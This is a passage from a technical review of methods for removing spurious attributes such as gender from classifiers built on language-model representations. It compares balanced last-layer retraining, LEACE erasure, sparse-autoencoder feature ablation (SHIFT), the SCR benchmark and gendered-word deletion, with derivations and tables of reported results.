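Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, identify minority examples by distance instead of by errors. They treat an example as a minority example if it is closer to the average vector of another class than to that of its own. For each class, they then find the midpoint between the average of the suspected minority examples and the average of the rest. If the guesses are right, this midpoint is the average the class would have if its groups were the same size. They learn how much to stretch or shrink each coordinate to move examples towards their class's midpoint, which shrinks the coordinates that carry the attribute. Finally, they fit a new classifier on equal numbers of suspected minority examples and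 others.

The method works only if the attribute is strong enough. In their model of the data, the vector contains $Bz$ and $y$, where $B$ is the strength of the attribute relative to the task, plus noise in other coordinates. The averages of the two classes are $(rB,1)$ and $(-rB,-1)$. For a minority example with $y=1$ and $z=-1$, which lies at $(-B,1)$, the squared distance to its own class average minus the squared distance to the other is

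$$4\,(rB^2-1)$$

This is positive only if $rB^2>1$. At $r=0.8$ the method will miss every minority example unless the attribute is at least 1.12 times as strong as the task, and at $r=1$ there are no minority examples to find. A classifier can still rely on a weaker attribute, and the classifier at the start of this section relies on one with $B=1$. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit weaker attributes.

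The table shows the worst-group accuracies that they report, in per cent. The last two methods use group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Let Samples Speak | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
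| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Li and colleagues report the best average, but only because of their score on CivilComments. On the other three datasets, their method averages 82.8, compared with 85.3 for deep feature reweighting and 86.0 for group DRO. Their CivilComments score of 79.5 would also exceed the upper limit that Hill and colleagues propose. But researchers score that dataset using either four groups or 16 overlapping ones, so the score may not be comparable with the figures that Li and colleagues copied from earlier papers.

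They also learned their transformation from the validation sets, without using the group labels, but on Waterbirds those sets are already balanced within each bird type. Some of the improvement on Waterbirds may therefore come from that balance, as the free lunch does.

### Unrecorded attributes and labels for tuning

Balancing removes the incentive to use an attribute only if someone has recorded that attribute. Suppose that nurses' biographies mostly come from hospital websites and professors' from university websites. We can represent this second attribute, $s$, by adding a third coordinate to the example, $x_3=s+\text{noise}$. Here $s$ also has correlation 0.8 with $y$ and is unrelated to $z$ among people with the same $y$. Balancing on $z$ brings the weight on $x_2$ to zero but leaves the weights on $x_1$ and $x_3$ in the ratio 0.61 to 0.20. Accuracy is 99.4 per cent for people whose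 $s$ matches their $y$ and 89.9 per cent for the rest.

The usual measure would not reveal this. Each of the four recorded groups contains nine people of the first kind for every one of the second, so each group scores about 98.5 per cent, higher than the 97.7 per cent of a classifier that ignores both attributes. Someone balancing the data has to know about the second attribute in advance, whereas someone reading dictionary features might notice it from features for hospital websites.

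Methods that train without attribute labels may still need them for tuning. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. With this tuning, even ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7 per cent on CelebA, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues got 46.9 per cent from ordinary training without using group labels.

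When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 15.6 for ordinary training and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. This left Just Train Twice with an average worst-group accuracy of 54.4 per cent over the four datasets, compared with 57.9 per cent for ordinary training. Li and colleagues nevertheless list Just Train Twice as needing no group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for tuning should also use them to fit the classifier.

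## What a few attribute labels change

Feature ablation needs no attribute labels, but this is an advantage only when labels are hard to get, and gender labels for biographies are easy to get. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns, and a short program could use the same method to find the male nurses whom the ambiguous set leaves out. The biographies therefore stand in for harder cases, such as an attribute that only a specialist can recognise, where a developer might be able to pay for ten labels or a hundred.

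None of the main experiments on SHIFT, LEACE and last-layer retraining compares the three methods while varying the number of attribute labels, so the table combines separate results with some calculations. It assumes the labelled examples come from all four groups.

| Attribute information | Feature ablation | Linear erasure | Balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A person reads the features | Impossible | Only by guessing the groups |
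| The attribute's name | A person or a language model judges the features | Possible with edited pairs of texts | Possible with edited texts |
| Population shares | As above, with a rough check of the result | Possible if sources differ in their shares | Partial, by favouring sources rich in the rare group |
| Ten or twenty labels | Labels find the strongest features | Leaves most of the attribute | Inaccurate |
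| A hundred or two | Labels find weaker features too | Incomplete, even with few dimensions | Works with few dimensions or a strong penalty |
| Thousands | Labels find most of the relevant features | Nearly complete | Works |

### Before anyone labels an example

Feature ablation is the only one of the three methods that can work on the ambiguous set without any information about the attribute. LEACE has nothing to estimate without that information, and the set has no minority examples for balanced retraining to find.

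Knowing the attribute's name lets a developer write labelled examples instead of collecting them. For example, the developer can take a biography, swap "she" and "her" for "he" and "his", change the first name and run both versions through the model. Both versions describe the same job in the same style, so subtracting one version's vector from the other's cancels most of the variation unrelated to gender. If the two vectors have a correlation of 0.95 in each coordinate, 20 such pairs estimate the average difference as precisely as 400 pairs of unrelated people would.

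The edit also turns female nurses into male ones, which breaks the perfect correlation in the ambiguous set. A developer can use the edited biographies with all three methods, either removing the average difference between versions with LEACE, training a new last layer on the edited text, or ablating the features that change most. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks used the synthetic approach to reduce race and gender bias in language models' hiring decisions.

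However, edited pairs reveal only the effects of what the edit changes. Gender was still predictable from the scrubbed biographies, which had no names or pronouns. A list of swaps can include words such as "husband", but no list covers every topic that men and women write about at different rates.

Good contrasting examples can be hard to get even when labels are easy to get. *Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses a 2024 project in which Karvonen and colleagues used dictionary features to stop a language model from writing regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. Marks says features suited the task because it was difficult to build a dataset that isolated the behaviour well enough to train a probe, and because changing the features had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

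The first reason surprised him somewhat. He had argued that interpretability would be useful where something structural prevents people from collecting good labelled data, but this dataset seemed only "tricky and annoying" to make. He guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that outperform the features. The example therefore supports feature ablation as a way to save effort, but only weakly supports it as a way to do something that can't be done with labels.

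Population shares are the next step up. Suppose a developer has two collections of nurses' biographies, $A$ and $B$, and knows from staff records what share of the people in each are women, $p_A$ and $p_B$, but not who they are. If female nurses have the same average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ in both collections, and male nurses the same average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$, then

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_A-\boldsymbol{\mu}_B=(p_A-p_B)\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

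Dividing by $p_A-p_B$ gives the direction that LEACE needs. With shares of 95 and 85 per cent, this multiplies any error in the averages by ten, so the estimate needs a hundred times as many biographies as it would with individual labels. That may be acceptable, because unlabelled biographies are easy to collect. The division also multiplies every other difference between the collections by ten, such as one hospital's house style. This is a worse problem, because more data does not reduce it. Shao and colleagues, who developed SAL, proposed a method in 2023 that erases an attribute using information about a population instead of labels on individual people.

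A developer can use the same arithmetic as a rough check on any repair, estimating the gap in true positive rates without knowing anyone's gender. If the classifier recognises 89 per cent of the nurses in the first collection and 87 per cent in the second, the two equations give true positive rates of 90 per cent for women and 70 per cent for men. However, small errors in the two accuracies produce large errors in the estimated gap.

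These formulas fail on the ambiguous set, which has no female professors and no male nurses. The difference between the professors' average and the nurses' average mixes profession with gender, and the gender shares can't be used to separate the two.

### How many labels LEACE needs

The formula in *LEACE* combines the covariance matrix of the representation with the covariance between the representation and the attribute. A developer can estimate the first accurately from a large unlabelled collection. Only the second requires attribute labels, and it determines which direction the edit removes.

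The following calculation is an illustration with idealised data. Code the attribute as $z=\pm1$, with both values equally common, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the whitened representation, which has $d$ uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity to estimate is $\mathbf{c}=\mathbb{E}[z\,\mathbf{u}]$. Its squared length is the share of the attribute's variance that a linear fit explains, so its length is at most 1. The estimate from $n$ labelled examples is

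$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{u}_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{c}}-\mathbf{c}\|^2=\frac{d-\|\mathbf{c}\|^2}{n}$$

Multiplying $\mathbf{u}_i$ by $\pm1$ does not change its squared length, which averages $d$, so the typical error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 entries, which gives an error of about 2.3 with 100 labels and 0.3 with 5,000. With 100 labels, the error is more than twice as long as the longest possible signal.

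Suppose gender is perfectly readable before the edit, so that $\|\mathbf{c}\|=1$. The error is then at right angles to $\mathbf{c}$, and its length $e$ is the tangent of the angle $\theta$ between the direction LEACE should remove and the one it does remove. Along the best remaining direction for predicting gender, the edited representation averages $\pm\sin\theta$ for the two genders, with a standard deviation of $\cos\theta$ within each. If the variation within each gender is normal, a new linear probe predicts gender with accuracy $\Phi(\tan\theta)=\Phi(e)$, where $\Phi(e)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $e$.

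Now suppose the developer uses the same labels to train a new last layer, with equal numbers of examples from each group, and that profession is also perfectly readable. The layer's weights are the estimated covariance with profession, which has the same error $e$. Its score averages $+1$ for one profession and $-1$ for the other, with noise of standard deviation $e$, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1/e)$.

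| Labelled examples | Gender still predictable after LEACE, 512 dimensions (%) | New last layer's accuracy, 512 dimensions (%) | Gender still predictable after LEACE, 20 dimensions (%) | New last layer's accuracy, 20 dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 91.6 | 76.6 |
| 100 | 98.8 | 67.1 | 66.9 | 98.9 |
| 200 | 94.5 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 76.3 | 91.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
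| 5,000 | 62.5 | 99.9 | 52.5 | 100.0 |

An error of 0.3 hardly affects the last layer, because the noise only has to be smaller than the signal. Erasure has to remove nearly all of the signal, so the same error leaves gender predictable 62.5 per cent of the time after LEACE. If the developer then refits the profession classifier on the ambiguous set, the classifier can still use the remaining gender signal as a shortcut.

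The new layer's mistakes are also more benign. In this idealised case, equal group sizes make its weight on the gender direction exactly zero, so it does not favour one gender even when having few labels makes it inaccurate for everyone.

An eraser fitted with too few labels is easy to mistake for a good one. LEACE makes the average vectors of men and women equal on the labelled examples used to fit it, so no linear probe can detect gender in those examples, even if there are only ten. A developer therefore has to test the edit on other labelled examples.

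Reducing the number of dimensions helps both methods. A developer can find the 20 directions with the most variance in unlabelled data and discard the rest, which lowers the error at 200 labels from 1.6 to 0.3. This also discards any task information in the other directions. The developer can keep that information by erasing only within the top 20 and leaving the other directions unchanged, but any gender signal in those directions then remains.

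Shrinkage is a gentler way to do this. Multiplying $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ by a constant would achieve nothing, because the projection depends only on its direction. Instead, the developer can add a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction before whitening, which reduces the influence of directions with little variance. If $s_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, the number of dimensions in the error formula becomes

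$$d_{\text{eff}}=\sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

For example, suppose 20 directions have variance 100, the other 492 have variance 1, and $\lambda=10$. The effective number of dimensions is then 63, and the error at 200 labels falls from 1.6 to 0.56. A gender signal in one of the 20 strong directions keeps 95 per cent of its length, but a signal in a weak direction keeps only 30 per cent, so the eraser would mostly miss it.

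Real representations are probably easier to work with than the 512-dimensional columns suggest. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted each new last layer to 532 images, each represented by 2,048 coordinates. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 69 per cent, but they got 87.7 per cent on the worst group even without a penalty on the weights. They averaged ten fits, which helps a little, but the larger reason is probably that most of the useful variation lies in far fewer than 2,048 directions, which would also help LEACE.

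### Choosing features with labels

A sparse autoencoder can make a few labels more useful, because choosing from a short list of features is easier than estimating a direction in 512 dimensions. SHIFT produced a list of 67 features. Suppose a developer labels ten women and ten men in the same profession and ablates every feature that is active for at least seven more people of one gender than the other. A feature for "she" that is active for 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men would have a 98 per cent chance of being ablated. For a feature that is unrelated to gender and active for half of all people, the chance would be 0.26 per cent. Even if all 67 features were like this, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.17.

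Twenty labels could therefore replace much of the reading in SHIFT, though this calculation is also only an illustration. The labelled people have to share a profession, because otherwise a feature for nursing would pass the test too. The test will almost never find a weak feature, such as one for "husband" that is active for 15 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men, and many such features together can let a refitted classifier recover gender.

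Most experiments that use labels to select features use far more than twenty labels, and some are easy to mistake for evidence about label-free ablation. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained specialised dictionaries for the biography task. They gave a search system five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text from the Pile, then continued training the general dictionaries on that text. This training, which they call unsupervised, uses no gender labels. For the ablation, however, they replaced human judgement with the feature skyline, which needs gender labels on the balanced set. They tried removing between 1 and 200 features and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on separate development data.

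They also tested general dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size, to imitate a dictionary that lacks relevant features. All figures are percentages on the balanced set.

| Dictionary | Treatment | Profession | Worst group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ablation | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| Specialised | Ablation | 90.2 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| General | Ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
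| Specialised | Ablation and retraining | 93.4 | 89.5 | 51.9 |
| General, cut down | Ablation | 80.5 | 48.6 | 68.2 |
| Specialised, cut down | Ablation | 89.6 | 78.8 | 52.2 |
| General, cut down | Ablation and retraining | 80.0 | 57.1 | 68.8 |
| Specialised, cut down | Ablation and retraining | 93.2 | 88.5 | 52.1 |

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise the increase in worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent. However, their figures for the full general dictionary match those of Marks and colleagues to the decimal, so they appear to come from the original experiment, in which people chose the features without labels. If so, the comparison changes both the dictionary and the method of selecting features. The 88.5 is also impossible if the four groups are equally large, because the profession and gender figures then imply an average of 86.8 per cent on male nurses and female professors, and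 the worst group cannot exceed that average. After retraining, the specialised dictionary's advantage is half a point.

The cut-down dictionaries give more useful evidence. With features missing from the dictionary, the classifier still followed gender 68.2 per cent of the time after ablation, and retraining on the ambiguous set left that figure at 68.8. Labels can't help choose features that the dictionary lacks, but a last layer trained on balanced examples doesn't depend on the dictionary.

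### Spurious Correlation Removal

The most widely used test of this kind is Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), an automated version of SHIFT that researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. It comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They train a probe on biased data such as male professors and female nurses, ablate some features, and measure how much of the possible improvement on balanced data this achieves:

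$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended label, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. If these are 60, 81 and 95 per cent, the score is 21/35, or 0.6.

The features come from a ranking. For a probe with weights $\mathbf{P}$, a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ gets the score

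$$I_i=(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{P})\,(\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are its average activations on texts with and without the concept. The score is high if the feature pushes the probe towards the concept and is more active when the concept is present.

Whether SCR needs attribute labels depends on which probe supplies $\mathbf{P}$. Karvonen and colleagues describe two versions. The first ranks the features with the biased probe, then uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to identify which of them are unrelated to the task. This is close to SHIFT and uses no gender labels to choose features. The second ranks the features with a probe trained to predict gender and ablates the top ones without this filtering. It requires gender labels on data where gender and profession are not perfectly correlated, the same labels that LEACE and balanced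 retraining need.

The language model was a mediocre judge of whether features were related to a concept. Karvonen and colleagues showed it the five passages on which a feature was most active and the tokens the feature promotes, and it rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. After that, agreement between the model and the hand labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model and a person each call half of the features related, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree on 72 per cent of them. The model tended to miss real connections, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any score above zero as a connection.

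Errors of this size may matter less than they seem to. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81 across sparse autoencoders, and the judge considered most of the gender probe's chosen features interpretable. The labelled version is therefore a good substitute for the judge-filtered one for ranking dictionaries. These results do not show how much accuracy a classifier loses when nobody has gender labels.

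On Pythia-70M, profession accuracy for professors and nurses rose from 72 to 91 per cent, and agreement with gender fell from 77 to 52 per cent. For architects and journalists, profession accuracy rose from 63 to 88 per cent. But these are the highest accuracies that any of the sparse autoencoders reached, and finding the best one requires balanced test data.

They also found that SHIFT does not need dictionaries throughout the model. Sixteen dictionaries of the original type, covering the embeddings and five layers, raised profession accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent. A single TopK dictionary, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of features active, raised it to 90 per cent.

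On Gemma-2-2B, the biased probes relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task and ablated profession features to make the probes better at predicting gender. For professors and nurses, accuracy on gender rose from 64 to 83 per cent while accuracy on profession fell from 86 to 65. This is a reasonable test of whether a dictionary separates two concepts, but the score is weak evidence of how well the method removes gender from a profession classifier.

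Karvonen and colleagues did not score LEACE, INLP or any other labelled eraser alongside the dictionaries, and the oracle is the only labelled reference in the SCR formula. They mention those erasers as related work and state that they aim to measure progress in sparse autoencoders, not to improve on the best erasure methods. A high SCR score therefore means that one dictionary did better than another, but it doesn't establish whether a developer with the same labels should use a dictionary instead of an eraser.

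Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included SCR as one of eight measures in a standard benchmark, *SAEBench*, and applied it to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. They ablated between 5 and 500 features and focused on the results for 20, few enough for a person to realistically inspect. On Gemma-2-2B, the best scores came from Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together. The researchers acknowledge that baseline methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks, but their main SCR results compare the autoencoders only with each other.

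They also found that enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features lowered SCR scores for most types of autoencoder, even when they varied how many features they ablated. They suspect that a larger dictionary splits one broad feature into many narrow ones, as when a single feature for women becomes separate features for female athletes, mothers and actresses. A person doing ablation without labels would then have more features to read and be more likely to miss some.

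Later papers have found small effects. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight dictionaries for Pythia-70M, used a probe trained on gender labels to find the 20 features most associated with gender, and ablated them. Across four pairs of professions, SCR scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.066. With the accuracies from the original SHIFT experiment, a score of 0.066 would be an improvement of two percentage points.

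The lowest scores came from dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that these dictionaries contained many near-copies of the same gender features, so removing 20 left others in place. Even with gender labels, ablation evidently fails if it removes too few features. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also used SCR to compare a new way of training dictionaries with the standard one. The new method improved scores at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M but not on Gemma-2-2B.

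SCR is unreliable even for ranking dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on artificial activations built from known features, so he could measure how well each dictionary recovered those features. When he ablated 10 features, the rank correlation between SCR score and dictionary quality was 0.65. It fell to −0.15 at 100 features and −0.64 at 500, where better dictionaries tended to score worse.

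He also built a perfect dictionary from the true features. With 10 features ablated, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. A possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, so the other nine ablations can only do damage. If so, the problem comes from fixing the number of ablations at 10, and a person who stopped after removing the relevant feature would avoid it.

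Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, recommends that researchers stop using SCR. His artificial data may differ from real language models in important ways, but he found a related problem on Gemma-2-2B. When he ablated 500 features, scores fell as the dictionaries trained, which would mean training made the dictionaries worse.

### A choice with 200 labelled biographies

Suppose a developer has a large ambiguous set, a sparse autoencoder for the model, and 200 biographies labelled with both profession and gender, 50 from each group.

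The developer should start by fitting a new last layer to the 200 biographies, either with a strong penalty on its weights or with the representation reduced to a few dozen dimensions. This takes minutes, and nobody has to read any features. With five-fold cross-validation, the developer can also test on the same biographies. They fit the layer on 160, test it on the other 40, and repeat this until every biography has been used for testing once. If a group has 50 test examples and the accuracy is 90 per cent, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

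SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the oracle on its worst group, and 50 people per group are too few to detect a difference of that size. If the new layer scores around 90 per cent, ablation takes more work and cannot visibly improve on it.

If the new layer scores only 75 per cent, the likely cause is too little data, and ablation becomes attractive. The developer can ablate the gender features, refit the classifier on the thousands of profession labels in the ambiguous set, and keep all 200 biographies for choosing the features and testing the result. LEACE could be used instead of ablation, but it is a weaker choice here. Even in the favourable 20-dimensional case, gender could still be predicted 62 per cent of the time after erasure with 200 labels, and using that remaining gender information would help a refitted classifier fit the ambiguous set.

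Now suppose the 200 biographies include 67 male professors, 67 female professors, 66 female nurses and no male nurses. Weighting cannot balance these groups. Every man is a professor, so gender predicts profession as long as men and nurses both have some weight. If the three groups have equal total weight, the correlation between gender and profession is 0.5.

The developer can instead fit the new layer to the 133 women alone. Gender does not vary among them, so it cannot help to separate nurses from professors, and a penalty on the weights keeps the layer from giving it weight by chance. In the earlier example with one coordinate for the task and one for the attribute, a least-squares fit to all three groups would recognise 92 per cent of male nurses. A fit to the women alone would recognise 97.7 per cent of male nurses, the same rate as for everyone else.

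This relies on the difference between nurses and professors being the same for men as for women. Erasing the difference between male and female professors from everyone's vectors relies on a similar assumption and also needs an accurate estimate of that difference. If biographies of male nurses emphasise different things, such as management or military service, both approaches can fail on them, and no one could tell from the 200 biographies.

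Feature ablation depends less on this assumption. Someone who recognises a feature for "she" can remove it without having seen a male nurse's biography, and before fitting the layer to the women's biographies. Swapping the pronouns and names in the 66 female nurses' biographies is a partial test, because if the classifier's answer changes, it must be using those words.

Real male nurses would be more useful than any of these substitutes, so the developer should search the unlabelled biographies for some, even if the search finds only ten. If the classifier recognised all ten, its true accuracy on male nurses could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it recognised only three, the developer would know that the repair had failed.

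## Checking whether a simpler method does as well

Feature ablation also has to be compared with methods that need no labelled biographies. Someone who knows enough to switch off a feature for "she" also knows enough to delete the word "she" from the training text, which takes a few lines of code and no sparse autoencoder. If deletion works equally well, the experiment still shows that ablation removes the reliance on gender, but it is not a reason to train a sparse autoencoder for this purpose.

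In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a forum post from March 2025, Marks calls this kind of comparison a "fair fight". A method based on understanding a model's internals is compared with methods that don't need that understanding, and all of them can use the same model and data. For example, a technique that uses examples of honest answers to make a model more honest should be compared with simply showing the model those examples or fine-tuning on them. In what he calls a "no holds barred" comparison, the alternative methods may also use newly collected data. Marks presents SHIFT as a method for a fair fight and concedes that generating synthetic data that isolates gender would work better.

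He recommends such tests because an explanation can be convincing but uninformative. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, often pick out a bird's beak and eye. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked just as good for a network with random weights, which suggests that the maps were mostly detecting edges. A method has to outperform the best simple alternative, and Marks and colleagues had missed one. They could think of only one suitable alternative, concept bottleneck probing.

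### Deleting the gendered words

The replication, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, first divided the 55 ablated features by where they occur in Pythia-70M. Ten are in the dictionary for the embeddings, and the other 45 come from later points in the model, where a token's vector can also depend on the words before it.

An embedding doesn't depend on context, so a feature that is active on "she" in one biography is equally active on it in every other. Suppose a probe reads the average embedding of a biography with $T$ tokens, in which token $t$ occurs $n_t$ times and has the embedding $\mathbf{E}_t$. Its score is

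$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}+b=\sum_t \frac{n_t}{T}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{E}_t)+b$$

Each word therefore adds a fixed amount to the sum every time it occurs, as in a classifier based on word counts. Deleting "she" removes its term. Ablating an embedding feature that is active only on "she" changes that term alone. In SHIFT, the vectors pass through several layers before reaching the probe, so the two edits are only roughly equivalent.

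The table gives percentages on the balanced set, with three results from the original experiment for comparison. Marks and colleagues used layer 4.

| Treatment | Layer | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| All 55 features ablated | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features ablated | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features ablated | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
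| All 55 features ablated, probe retrained | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5 | not reported |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

Ablating the ten features that respond to individual words helped the worst group more than ablating the other 45 together. Ablating either set alone achieved more than four fifths of the gain in accuracy from ablating all 55, so the two ablations probably remove much the same signal at different points in the model.

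For the last two rows, the researchers deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1, this matched SHIFT with retraining, without requiring a dictionary or anyone to read features.

At layer 4, however, deletion was 6.6 points less accurate than SHIFT with retraining. This may be because the deletion list didn't include first names or words such as "husband", which the model may have combined into a clearer signal of gender by layer 4. Another possible reason is that removing pronouns makes sentences ungrammatical, which could disturb the later layers more. The worst-group accuracy and the agreement with gender at layer 4 would help distinguish these explanations, but the post includes neither.

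The choice of layer 1 also needs a justification that doesn't depend on the test results. Someone with only the ambiguous set would probably see near-perfect accuracy at both layers and couldn't tell which probe was better. One could argue in advance for an early layer because it has mixed less information between words, but then SHIFT should have the same choice of layer. The replication shows that a simple method can reach SHIFT's accuracy on this task, but not that it does so under identical conditions.

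On another language model, the researchers trained a probe directly on the average embedding, which makes it a classifier of the kind in the formula above. After they deleted the gendered words, it reached 92.7 per cent, although it had trained on the ambiguous set. A probe trained on unbiased data reached only 89 per cent. The post notes that this order holds for one particular random seed, so differences of a few points between methods may be noise. (Training on Pythia's own embeddings worked less well.)

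Professors and nurses are evidently so easy to tell apart by vocabulary that the task hardly requires a language model. Gender can probably still be predicted after the deletion, as it could from the scrubbed biographies, but the strongest gender cues are gone, and the words about nursing and academia are informative enough that the probe relies little on the weaker ones.

### Marks's reply

Marks accepted the main criticism in the comments, that a method with the same resources can match SHIFT on this task. He then distinguished whether a method works as intended from whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT would not have worked as intended if the ablations had left enough gender information for the probe to relearn the same rule. It passed that test, but deletion undermines the claim that it does better than simpler methods.

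He also anticipated the defence that word deletion will obviously fail on other tasks, while nothing suggests that SHIFT will. He doubted the second claim. If SHIFT succeeded only because its ablations amount to deleting gendered words, it should fail wherever deletion fails. In the later post he worried that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion", just as saliency maps seemed to be a fancy way of detecting edges.

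The best evidence against this worry is that ablating the 45 later features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4 to 58.5 per cent. Marks called such results "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. That seems right, because a feature in a later layer can still respond mainly to the word "she". Someone would have to check whether those features are active in biographies without the gendered words.

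One remaining advantage, which Marks mentioned as a minor point, is that a person who reads through the features may discover an attribute nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing the attribute beforehand. The biographies are no test of this, since everyone involved knew that the attribute was gender. In a comment on another post that month, Marks said he wasn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such correlations. He put more weight on removing a known attribute without labelled examples of it, which word deletion also does here.

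### All 28 professions

Removing gendered words is much less effective on the full Bias in Bios dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues compared it with INLP by how strongly the gender gap in true positive rates correlates with the share of women in each profession. With summed word vectors, INLP lowered this correlation from 0.896 to 0.425. For biographies without names and pronouns, they cite a correlation of 0.71 from De-Arteaga and colleagues. INLP therefore did better, even though it left the gendered words in the text.

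But they didn't compare the sizes of the gaps. If scrubbing halved the gap in every profession, the correlation would stay the same, so this measure can miss a real improvement.

Another of their experiments shows that a hand-picked list of word pairs can miss much of the gender information in word vectors. They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "mary" and "john", and removed the direction between the two words in each pair from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier could still tell male-biased from female-biased words with 80.7 per cent accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions that INLP had learned from labels, accuracy was only 54.4 per cent. They conclude that many of the ways vectors encode gender are hard for people to imagine.

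Feature ablation could have an advantage over a word list in this respect, because the person only has to recognise a relevant feature when it appears in the list of features. The experiment shows that a word list leaves room for improvement. But INLP found its directions using labels, so the experiment doesn't show that someone reading features would achieve that improvement.

Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023) tested a more careful form of word removal in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*. They replaced words instead of deleting them, because models like RoBERTa are sensitive to sentence structure. They gave everyone the first name Camille, made all pronouns and titles the same gender, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the neutralised biographies. They found no statistically significant difference between using "she" for everyone and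 using "he".

They compared this with a method that keeps the original text but uses gender labels during training. It adds a penalty when the model gives men and women in the same profession different probabilities for that profession:

$$W_2^2=\int_0^1\big(H_0^{-1}(\tau)-H_1^{-1}(\tau)\big)^2\,d\tau$$

Here $H_0^{-1}(\tau)$ and $H_1^{-1}(\tau)$ are the probabilities below which a share $\tau$ of each gender falls. In an invented example, the model gives three male surgeons probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being surgeons, and three female surgeons 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Pairing them in order from highest to lowest gives differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average of their squares is 0.02. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of this average, which is zero only when the two distributions match.

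Jourdan and colleagues applied the penalty to surgeons and models, the only two professions with enough data and a gap of more than ten percentage points. Over five training runs, neutralising the text greatly reduced the gap for surgeons, and the penalty reduced it further. For models, neutralising the text had little effect, but the penalty cut the gap almost in half. The penalised classifier was slightly less accurate than the original and clearly more accurate than the one trained on neutralised text.

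The contrast between surgeons and models suggests that how much word removal helps depends on where the gender signal is. This is probably because male and female surgeons write similar biographies apart from the pronouns, while male and female models describe different kinds of work.

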